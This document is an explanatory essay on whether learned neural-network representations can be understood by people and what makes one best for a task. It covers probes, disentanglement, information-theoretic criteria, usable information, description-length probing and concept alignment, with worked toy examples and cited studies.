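# Can learned representations be made understandable to people, and what makes one best for a task?

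## What a learned representation is, and why text is the easy case

A learned representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before it produces an output. The input may be a photograph, a protein or a sentence, and the output a label, a predicted structure or the next word. Nobody chose what each number should stand for. For years, researchers have asked whether people can understand these numbers and which numbers would be best for a given task.

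A neural network is a program built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function; the results are the next layer's input. The weights start random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, but each unit's *activation*, the value it takes, varies with the input. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, compares the weights to a dictionary and the activations to the result of a lookup. Two pictures of the same dog can differ in most of their pixels and still produce similar activations.

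The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns the input into the representation. The input x is a list of d numbers, the encoder is a function g from ℝᵈ to ℝᵏ, and the representation is g(x). Often k is much smaller than d. The course notes give the example of a photograph of trash cans in front of a fence. The photograph has millions of pixel values, which a person drawing the scene from memory would replace with a rough sketch and a few labels. But k can also be larger than d, as it is in many recent networks. Biologists and language researchers usually call the representation an *embedding*.

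A *feature* is one component of a representation that someone treats as a unit of meaning. It can be a single neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or an entry in a larger dictionary computed from the activations. A *concept* is a property that a person can recognise and use, whether or not it has a name. Some researchers, including Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, count any distinct and reusable unit of information as a concept, even one that no human description fits. The narrower sense is more useful for asking what people understand, but the wider one also covers whatever a network computes with that may not correspond to anything people recognise. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the gap between models and people geometrically. A model's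 state is a point in a space E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations. People think in another space, E_h, whose axes are concepts. Interpreting the model means finding a map from E_m to E_h, and the map need not be perfect.

A representation's *reader* is whatever uses it, whether a simple classifier, a larger network or a person. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train as a reader to test what can be recovered from a representation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, and found that the deeper the layer, the better these probes could separate the classes. Kim and colleagues used the same method to find a direction for "striped". They trained a linear classifier to tell the activations for pictures of striped things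 from those for random pictures, then took the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In a 2024 experiment described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to the language model Llama-3-8B and used the activations of its twelfth layer to predict which were true, with 94% accuracy on clear-cut cases. Such a result shows that a simple reader can recover the information, but not that a person could have found it by looking at the numbers or that the network itself uses it.

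### Two codes for a disc

How well a representation suits a task is a separate question from whether people can understand it. ESM2 is a network trained on protein sequences to fill in amino acids that its makers have hidden. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Biologists* that scientists have used its embeddings to predict structure, annotate function and score mutations. They also say that nobody can read those embeddings directly. No one could point to the number that reflects an amino acid's polarity, for example, and one number may mix several properties. Conversely, anyone can understand the representation produced by an encoder that outputs zero for every input, and a textbook chapter also called *Representation Learning* gives it as the extreme case of a code that is very easy to model "but is also useless".

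There is a subtler case between these extremes, which a toy example makes exact. Suppose pictures of discs differ only in size s and brightness b. We measure each as a deviation from the average disc, so s = 1 means one standard deviation larger than average and b = −1 means one standard deviation dimmer. We assume s and b are independent standard Gaussian variables (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). We can then compare two encoders.

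- Code A outputs (s, b).
- Code B outputs (u, v), where u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

Code B keeps all the information in Code A, because s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 recover the original pair exactly. It also has the same distribution as Code A. Both u and v have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. Someone who received a million codes without the pictures could not tell which encoder had produced them. Code B is Code A with its axes turned by 45 degrees and one of them flipped, which leaves the distribution unchanged because the cloud of points is round.

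Yet only Code A has axes that a person would name, size and brightness. Researchers call such a code *disentangled*, meaning that each component responds to at most one underlying factor. In the other code, u is high for discs that are big and bright, but u = 1.41 fits a disc with s = 1 and b = 1, a very large disc of average brightness, and a very bright disc of average size. A person who wants to know how big the disc is has to calculate it from both of that code's numbers.

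A linear probe, by contrast, can read size exactly from either code, using the weights (1, 0) on Code A and (1/√2, 1/√2) on Code B. A reader restricted to a single component still gets size perfectly from Code A, but from Code B its best guess, u/√2, accounts for only half the variance. If the task is instead to find discs whose size and brightness add up to more than zero, Code B is better for that reader, because u alone gives the answer. So a claim that one of these codes is better is incomplete unless it specifies a task and a reader. MIT quotes the standard textbook line that a good representation "makes a subsequent learning task easier", which mentions a task but not a human reader. Conklin (2025) writes in *Information Structure in Mappings* that interpretability "has an audience: humans", and humans have weak intuitions about long lists of numbers.

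There may be no reason for training to produce Code A. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, and *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) points out that networks have been trained without that constraint. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would do this by carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, which researchers worked out only afterwards. The mismatch is not universal, though. AlphaZero learned chess purely by playing itself, yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations.

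The board game Othello provides a real counterpart to the discs. Othello-GPT is a network that learns to predict which moves are legal next from lists of moves alone, without being told that there is a board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read the state of each square. Accuracy was about 75% when they labelled the squares black, white or empty, not far above the 62% from always guessing the most likely state. It rose to 99.6% when they labelled the squares mine, yours or empty, from the viewpoint of the player to move. The network also contained the information about black and white, since a small nonlinear probe recovered it with 98.7% accuracy, but not on the axes that people had first thought of.

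The Othello mismatch is a little worse than the one between the disc codes, because converting "mine" to "black" means swapping the labels on every other move, which no fixed weighted sum can do. The new labels also describe something the network uses to predict moves. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for a chosen square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Although "mine" and "yours" are easy to understand, someone still had to think of trying them.

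### What text makes easy

That kind of guesswork is much easier with text, because a language model's input and output are words, and so is the explanation a person wants. To interpret a feature that is active on the word "British", for example, a researcher can print the passages that activate it most, mark the spot in each, and read them. Speakers of the language already agree on what the words mean. The activations in the middle of a language model are as opaque as any others, but text makes it easier to collect evidence about a feature and write down what that evidence has in common.

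Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring how much easier text is by comparing it with sound inside a single network. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* studies CosyVoice3, which turns written text into speech and handles both in the same stream of activations. The researchers extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They then gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro the examples that most activated each feature, as marked text or one-second sound clips, and had it write a one-sentence label. To test each label, they had Gemini rate how well fresh examples fit it. The score is the probability that a true example outranks a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels scored 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features,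 and 0.558 for features active on both. Text features scored highest in every layer they tested.

Two things could inflate the gap. The same Gemini model wrote and graded the labels, and it may handle text better than sound, in which case part of the difference comes from the labeller rather than the features. Many of the text features were also shallow and easy to label, since each was active on a single word, a fragment such as "ang" or a four-digit year. Despite the low audio scores, linear probes on the same network distinguished laughter, emotions and accents from neutral speech almost without error from the eighth layer on, though the laughing and neutral clips came from different collections, and recording conditions may have helped. For sound, then, finding a known concept in the network worked well, but describing what a given feature represented did not.

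Other kinds of data are hard for people in different ways. In images, a single pixel is too small a unit to mean anything alone. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) notes that people go by strokes and other larger shapes. They can also look at the whole picture and say what is in it, but that helps less with a physicist's image of ultracold atoms. For such images, *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) reports the usual finding about image networks, that no single neuron typically matches one concept and the evidence is spread over many neurons.

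Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* that audio is so dense that engineers usually compress it before a generative network receives it. After this extra step, the compressed units no longer correspond to anything a listener could pick out, so Paek, Zang and colleagues tied features to quantities that acousticians can measure. Linear probes on the features identified the correct bin out of 66 for pitch 75 to 87% of the time, but the correct bin out of 20 for timbre only 17 to 46% of the time. Musicians also have an exact notation for pitch, though this may be a coincidence.

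A protein of 300 amino acids can be written as a string of 300 letters from an alphabet of 20, and the design of ESM2 is based on language models. But while any fluent reader can check whether a sentence is grammatical, the rules that determine which amino-acid sequences fold and function are largely unknown. DNA also has no spaces between its words, so model builders must decide where each unit begins and ends. Cai and colleagues compare the work to deciphering an extinct language with no living speaker to confirm the grammar. When a network trained on these sequences does well on a test, it is hard to tell whether it has learned a general rule or a shortcut, because there is no known rule to compare it with.

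Raw readings from wearable sensors are already ambiguous. *AnyMo* (2026) observes that similar motion-sensor traces can come from different activities, depending on who is moving, how, and in what context. People have also captioned millions of photographs but written very few descriptions of sensor recordings, so *SensorLM* (2025) had to generate descriptions automatically for 59 million hours of recordings from more than 103,000 people. For time series in general, *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that knowledge of what networks encode "remains limited", in contrast with language and vision.

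Most research has studied the models whose representations are easiest to read. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of work on the inner mechanisms of networks had covered just three families of models, two that process text and one that classifies images. They called it "a somewhat open question" how far the findings carry over to anything else, and suggested that researchers may need to study a broader range of models and kinds of data and look for methods that work on all of them. Their review had 29 contributors from across the field, so it is decent evidence of what specialists considered unsettled. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed transfer beyond transformers, the network design behind today's language models, as an open problem. A method that carries over to a new design may still fail on a new kind of data, or the reverse. ESM2,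 for example, is a transformer, but its embeddings remain unreadable.

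## What "best" means when only prediction counts

There are several exact definitions of "best" for when a representation only has to support predictions and no person has to understand it. Each definition leaves out something that can change which representation is best.

*Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2013) was an influential early attempt to define a good representation by listing the qualities it should have. A good representation should change smoothly with the input, build abstract features out of simpler ones, and give each independently varying factor its own component. It should serve many tasks at once and change slowly during a video. Most of its components should be zero for any one input, and the relations between components should be simple, ideally linear.

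These qualities conflict, and the list does not weight them. According to the review, a code of N units can distinguish up to about 2ᴺ regions of the input space if all the units can be active, but only about 2ᵏ if just k are active at a time. A sparser code is therefore less expressive. Invariance also conflicts with disentangling. An invariant feature does not change with things that are irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting in a photograph, while a disentangled code keeps the lighting in its own component. Bengio and colleagues preferred to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical, because it is often hard to tell in advance which factors will matter. They left open how to turn that preference into a training objective. Twelve years later, Conklin still wrote that the field lacks a clear understanding of which structures are desirable.

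### Keeping what matters and dropping the rest

Information theory offers a stricter approach. The entropy H(Y) of a quantity Y measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is; a fair coin toss has 1 bit. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = E[ log₂ ( p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ) ]

The mutual information I(Z; Y) is zero when Z and Y are independent and equals H(Y) when Z determines Y. If an encoder computes Z from an input X, then I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y), because computation on X cannot add information about Y. This is the data processing inequality.

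A representation Z is *sufficient* for Y if I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y), so the encoder has lost no information about the target. It is *minimal* if it has the smallest I(Z; X) of all sufficient representations, so it carries as little other information as possible. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) define the optimal representation for a task as the minimal sufficient one in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*. They argue that a predictor can then do as well as it could from the raw input, without irrelevant detail that might hurt it on new examples.

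Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, four of cats and four of dogs, and the task is to name the animal. A code that gives the picture's number is sufficient, with I(Z; X) = 3 bits. A code that gives only the animal is also sufficient, and it is minimal, with I(Z; X) = 1 bit. The optimal representation is therefore the answer itself, or the probability of each answer given the picture if the pictures leave some doubt. This definition is correct, but it leaves nothing for the reader to do, and information that might help with a second task doesn't count in a representation's favor.

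Exact sufficiency may also permit very little compression. If every photograph gives "dog" a slightly different probability, a sufficient code has to keep all the photographs apart. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of this literature, says that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics and that this led to a softer criterion, the *information bottleneck*. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, choose the encoder that minimises

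L = I(Z; X) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term is how much information the code retains about the input, and the second is how much of that information concerns the target. Each bit about the target offsets β bits retained about the input. In the example of the eight pictures, a constant code scores 0, the animal code 1 − β and the picture code 3 − β. At β = 2 those scores are 0, −1 and 1, so the animal code is best because its score is lowest. If β is below 1, the constant code is best, because a bit about the target then offsets less than the one bit about the input needed to keep it.

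Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder:

p(z | x) ∝ p(z) exp( −β D[ p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z) ] )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An input is likely to receive the code whose prediction about Y is closest to its own. Two inputs that look nothing alike get the same code if they give the same prediction about Y, and β determines how different their predictions must be for them to get separate codes.

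Someone still has to choose β, since there is "no single right solution for the tradeoff", according to the 1999 paper. Someone also has to choose Y. In the paper's example of recorded speech, a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave. An encoder for transcription can therefore discard nearly everything, including what makes the voice recognisable, but it has to keep those features if Y is the speaker's identity.

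Tian and colleagues measured this effect on synthetic videos in which a handwritten digit drifted across a photograph. They trained encoders by contrastive learning, a method that needs no labels. The encoder learns to give similar codes to two views of the same thing and different codes to views of different things, so it tends to keep whatever the two views share. Here, one view was a run of video frames, and the other was a single later image that matched the video in its digit, its background or the digit's position, while the remaining factors varied at random. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained linear readers on its codes for three tasks. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time on the digit and on the background.

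| What the two views shared | Error on the digit | Error on the background | Error on the position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

Each encoder did best on the task that matched its training, and the encoder for digits scored close to chance on backgrounds. But the encoder for position also kept some information about the digit.

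No single code can be best for every task if the best code must be minimal as well as sufficient. If an image determines which digit it shows, and digits and backgrounds are independent, then a minimal sufficient code for the digit contains no information about the background, so no code can be minimal and sufficient for both. Without the minimality requirement, a code containing all three factors would serve every task, but so would the raw video, and the raw input would always tie for best. A code containing all three factors can also be hard to learn. In the table's last row, where the views shared all three, the encoder learned the background and almost nothing about the digit. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background supplied most of the shared bits and so gave the encoder a shortcut.

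How much to discard therefore depends on how much one knows about later tasks. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues used pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same photograph as the two views and moved the patches further apart so that they shared less information. Accuracy on later classification tasks rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) emphasizes the risk of discarding too much. It argues that contrastive encoders can fit the shared information too closely and lose what a later task needs, and proposes making the code keep more information about the input. The two papers are mostly compatible, because discarding information is safe for someone who knows the task, while Bengio and colleagues' advice to keep most of it is better for someone who does not.

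### What a reader can extract

A more serious defect of these criteria is that, even with a fixed task and a fixed β, they can't distinguish a code from a one-to-one transformation of it. If h is a one-to-one function, then I(h(Z); Y) = I(Z; Y), because anyone who has h(Z) can recover Z. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves this formally for continuous one-to-one functions. The penalty I(Z; X) stays the same too. So the two disc codes, (s, b) and its rotated version, are equally sufficient, equally minimal and equally good under the bottleneck for any target, as a code and its encrypted copy would be.

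*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) shows that representations with the same mutual information can differ in how well a linear classifier predicts from them. The researchers gave encoders the top halves of handwritten digits and used a linear probe to identify the digit from the encoders' output. On raw pixels, the probe was right about 85% of the time. The encoders were invertible by construction, so they all had the same, maximal mutual information whatever their weights. Training one to increase a standard estimate of mutual information raised the probe's accuracy above the level for pixels, although the true value could not have changed. Training another to make linear classification as hard as possible lowered accuracy well below that level. The researchers also point out that a PNG file preserves every pixel of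 an image, yet a linear classifier would probably do worse on the file's compressed bits than on the pixels.

Methods that claimed to maximise mutual information did produce good representations, but Tschannen and colleagues attribute the methods' success largely to the design of the encoders and the particular estimates of mutual information. In the researchers' experiments, looser estimates sometimes led to better representations than tighter ones.

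Newer measures can have the same defect. Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 for the fraction of task-relevant information that passes through an interpretable representation. One of its axioms gives the same score to any two representations that differ only by an invertible linear map or a smooth change of coordinates. This independence from the choice of axes is often desirable, but the two disc codes differ only in their axes, so they would get the same score.

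Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repaired the definition by adding the reader to it. Let V be a class of readers, such as all linear classifiers. Each reader f looks at z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to every possible value y of the target. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value, which is 0 for a confident correct answer and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the lowest average penalty that its members can reach:

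H_V(Y | Z) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[z](y) ]

The *usable information* in Z about Y is the improvement that comes from seeing Z:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

The symbol ∅ means that the reader sees nothing and must give the same prediction every time. The definition also requires that a reader can ignore its input, so seeing Z never worsens the best prediction the class can make. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the variance explained in linear regression if V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error. Measured by variance explained, a reader limited to one component gets twice as much usable information about size from the first disc code as from the second.

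For example, let a and b be independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let the target Y be a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The pair (a, b) determines Y, so I((a, b); Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

A linear reader computes w₁a + w₂b + w₀ and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. With all weights at zero, it gives both answers probability ½, for a penalty of 1 bit. No other weights do better. The average penalty is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so any point with zero slope is a global minimum. The slope is zero at zero weights because neither a nor b alone is correlated with a XOR b. The best linear reader therefore does no better than someone who sees nothing, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

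We can recode the pair as (a, c), where c = a XOR b, without losing information, since b = a XOR c. A linear reader can now put a large weight on c and ignore a. As the weight grows, the penalty approaches 0, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The new code is also a pair of independent fair bits, so the two codes have identical distributions, as the disc codes did.

| Code | Mutual information with a XOR b | Linearly usable information about a XOR b | Linearly usable information about b |
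|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (a, c) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last column shows that the recoding is not an improvement in general. Recovering b from the new code requires computing XOR again. A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR, so for that class of readers both codes hold 1 usable bit about either target.

Usable information also breaks the data processing inequality, because computation can create it. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has, but a person or a language model gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. This is a strength of usable information, since by the ordinary measure no encoder could improve on raw pixels, and learning representations would look pointless. Restricting the readers can also make information easier to estimate. Mutual information is hard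 to estimate for long lists of numbers, but Xu and colleagues prove that for simple classes, such as linear readers with bounded weights, the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) redefines sufficiency and minimality in terms of what readers in V can extract. A representation is sufficient for V if some reader in V can reach the lowest possible loss from it. It is minimal if readers in V can extract as little as possible about input details that are irrelevant to the label. The paper proves that if a representation has both properties, any reader in V that fits its training examples as well as possible will also do as well as possible on new ones. Irrelevant details may remain in the representation, as long as readers in V cannot extract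 them and overfit.

The choice of reader class affects results outside toy problems. *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) compares three representations of optimisation problems, which a program uses to decide which solver to run. Linear probes predicted the solvers' performance best from the learned visual representation in all four settings. But when a nonlinear selector had to pick the solver, that representation was not the best in three of the four. In the fourth, it beat its two rivals but did worse than always running the solver with the best record on the training problems. The task also changed slightly, from predicting performance to choosing a solver, so the reversal may not be due to the reader alone. Still, the representation that does best under linear probes may not be the best one for the system that someone will actually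 run.

Other recent evaluations change the model used to read a representation, or the part of the network it reads from. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) replaces the usual classifier, which has a fixed set of labels, with a decoder that answers questions in words from a single embedding. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 probing runs on vision models. Probes usually read a network's final layer, but across 270 model-dataset pairs, the best layer and module often did substantially better. Picking the best of many candidates after the fact somewhat overstates the gain, but the final layer is still a poor guide to how useful a network's representations can be.

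Whether two representations count as the same also depends on the reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that codes which look different to a limited reader can be identical to a more capable one. It also proves a result that might reduce the number of tasks one has to test. If two codes hold the same information about a detailed target, such as a dog's breed, they hold the same information about anything that follows from it, such as whether the dog is a terrier. For restricted readers, this equality carries over only if they can also compute the coarser answer from the detailed one. In the coin-toss example, a linear reader can identify the pair (a, b) perfectly from either code but can extract a XOR b from only one of them.

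### How many labels the reader needs

Usable information describes the best reader in a class, but finding that reader takes training on labelled examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, started from a case where accuracy, which ignores this effort, can make a layer seem to encode random tags better than grammar. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word's part of speech. They also used a control task devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which every word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen tag that the probe can only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the random one.

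Their alternative is to measure how briefly one could transmit the labels. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, she sends a first small block of t₁ labels with no compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. The probe's predictions let Alice send the next block more cheaply, because a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With S blocks, the total is

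L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly makes most of the transmission cheap. One that reaches the same accuracy only after seeing nearly all the data has already run up a large bill.

On the lowest layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302, which was now the expected order. On the next layer, the figures were 96 and 515. Voita and Titov also tried a second method, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels, and the total counts the bits for both. It gave similar figures for the lowest layer, 163 and 267 kilobits. This method also prunes units the probe does not need. The probe's two hidden layers shrank to 33 and 49 units for the real task, but only to 214 and 137 for the random one. A regularity that takes few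 examples to learn also tended to need only a small probe.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random task than for the real one in eight of ten probe designs, while description length never favoured the random task. The random seed alone could change whether ELMo's middle or top layer had the higher accuracy. The probe's high accuracy on random tags was real, because the lowest layer identifies words very well and a probe with enough examples can use that to memorise any list. But accuracy after training doesn't measure how much effort the training took.

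Description length still depends on how many labels there are to send, and this can reverse a ranking. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an extreme example that extends XOR to many bits. The input is a string of d random bits, and the label is the parity (odd or even) of a hidden subset of them. One representation is the label itself, flipped at random with probability α. The other is the raw string. With d = 100 and α = 0.1, the noisy label gives 90% accuracy however many examples the reader has. The noisy label is much better when there are 50 examples, because a reader given the raw string can then do little better than guess. With 120 examples, the raw string is better for a reader that can solve linear equations in arithmetic modulo 2. Such a reader identifies the subset exactly once it has 100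 linearly independent examples, and the chance that 120 examples don't include them is less than one in a million.

The same thing happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits from MNIST: raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of colour photographs), and the compressed code of an autoencoder trained on the digits. They trained probes on each representation with different numbers of labels and measured the average penalty on new digits, in natural-log units. The last column gives the number of labels needed to reduce the penalty to 0.1.

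| Representation | Penalty with 60 labels | Penalty with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder code | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |

The autoencoder's code was the best of the three with 60 labels and the worst with 31,936. The top representation by description length also changed, from the autoencoder's code to that of the network trained on photographs. On ELMo, the lowest layer was best by description length with 461 labels but far behind the other two with 474,838. A researcher with a small test set could easily have chosen the wrong layer for a large application.

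Whitney and colleagues' remedy is to fix the quality of prediction and measure the cost of reaching it. If L(n) is the expected penalty after training on n labels and ε is the largest penalty that the application can tolerate, they propose two measures:

- ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε
- surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over all n

The table's last column gives the first measure for ε = 0.1. The second measure adds up how far the probe falls short of the target until it gets there. With too few labels, both measures give only a lower bound, which shows that it is too early to choose. At 60 labels, none of the three digit representations had reached the target, so there was no basis for calling one the best.

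This makes the dependence on data explicit, but the best representation now depends on ε instead. In the parity example, someone who needs 90% accuracy should take the noisy label, and someone who needs 99% should take the raw string. Whitney and colleagues accept this and say that ε should be part of a system's design specification. They also allow that ordinary accuracy may be the right measure when the amount of data will never change, and mutual information when labels are free and unlimited. Their measures still depend on the training algorithm, so one still has to choose a reader.

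One recent approach removes one of these choices, the task. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Their quick estimate is the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss, which closely resembles surplus description length. The measure applies to datasets, not representations, and they found that it correlates with how well models do on data unlike their training data. But it doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, and they say it doesn't guarantee success on one.

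Another approach broadens the idea of a reader to include further training of the whole network, since people often do this for their own tasks. Such training changes the representation as well as the classifier on top. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines what behaviour it can bring out of a given network under stated limits on information and optimisation. These limits serve the same purpose as the class of readers and the number of labels do for a probe.

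"Best" therefore has a definite meaning only for a given task, class of readers and amount of data. Whitney and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish a labelled dataset for the task, a standard algorithm for training probes, and the loss that counts as success. Laboratories can then compare representations by how many labels each one needs to reach that loss.

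## What it means for a person to understand a representation

A probe's error rate measures how well it reads a representation, but a person can understand a feature in one respect and not in another. Suppose a model uses Code A, the pair (s, b) for a disc's size and brightness, to decide whether to accept the disc. At least four abilities could count as understanding s.

- *Naming* the feature means attaching a word to it, here "size".
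- *Predicting its response* means looking at a new disc and saying roughly what value s will take.
- *Simulating the model* means predicting its output, accept or reject. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) defines *simulatability* as how easily a person can predict a model's outputs for new inputs from its previous outputs.
- *Predicting the effect of a change* means saying what the model would output if someone raised s from 1 to 2 and left b alone.

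Someone who takes a label such as "red" at face value can mispredict a model's judgements. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested whether CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2 ranked them correctly. These models connect images with text, and researchers use such models to label pictures with concepts automatically. All three models' rankings were far from the correct order, and for two of them the answer could depend on which copy came first. Yet the researchers recovered the correct order from Moondream2's encoder by matching each picture's activations to those of reference pictures sorted by redness.

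A person can also be right about a representation's name and response but wrong about the effect of changing it. In another experiment, Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 named concepts between the input and the prediction of the next word. One model could use only the concepts, while another also had a side channel for unnamed information. The model with the side channel detected the concepts slightly more accurately, but changing a concept affected its predictions only about a third as much as in the other model.

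### Understanding as communication

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) treat understanding as communication between a machine and one specific person. The machine turns a picture into numbers, and the person turns the same picture into their own concepts, which need not match its true causes. For example, most people know nothing about the biology that makes an apple look ripe and rely on "redness" instead. A colour-blind person may be unable to tell apart wavelengths that helped produce the picture.

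A person understands their own concepts by definition, but the names of those concepts may not keep their meaning when applied to the machine's numbers. When they do, the match is called *concept alignment*. Marconato and colleagues explain it with a *name transfer* game. The player has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's numbers. Turning a knob changes one property of the picture that the numbers represent. If the player can work out which number belongs to which knob, each number gets its knob's name.

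We can play this game with the disc codes, where u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2, and with a third code that replaces size with its square.

| Code | Turning size up by 1 | Turning brightness up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: (s, b) | First number rises by 1, second stays put | First number stays put, second rises by 1 |
| B: (u, v) | Both rise by 0.71 | First rises by 0.71, second falls by 0.71 |
| C: (s², b) | First number rises or falls, second stays put | First number stays put, second rises by 1 |

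The player finishes after two turns with Code A, but with Code B each knob changes both numbers, so neither number can be called "size" or "brightness".

Code C fails in a different way. Only the size knob changes the first number, so the player knows that the number depends on size. But turning size up from −1 to 0 lowers the number from 1 to 0, and turning it up again raises the number back to 1, so a very small disc and a very large one get the same value. A player who treats this number as "size" will be misled about half the time.

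The formal definition requires that each machine number zⱼ depend on a single human concept, apart from independent noise nⱼ:

zⱼ = μⱼ(c_π(j), nⱼ)

Here π(j) says which concept goes with number j, and μⱼ is the function that turns the concept's value into the number. There are two conditions:

- If that concept stays fixed, the number does not respond when anything else changes, including things for which the person has no concept.
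- As the concept increases, the average value of the number always rises or always falls.

Code B violates the first condition and Code C violates the second. The code (b³, −3s) satisfies both, since the player only has to learn that the names have changed places and that the second number falls as discs get bigger. Several numbers may also correspond to one concept, as long as every concept has at least one number.

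Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Disentanglement places no limit on how complicated μⱼ may be, so a disentangled code can still fail, as Code C does. For example, μⱼ could put the values of size in an arbitrary order. The first condition also rules out concept leakage, in which a component named for one concept carries information about something else.

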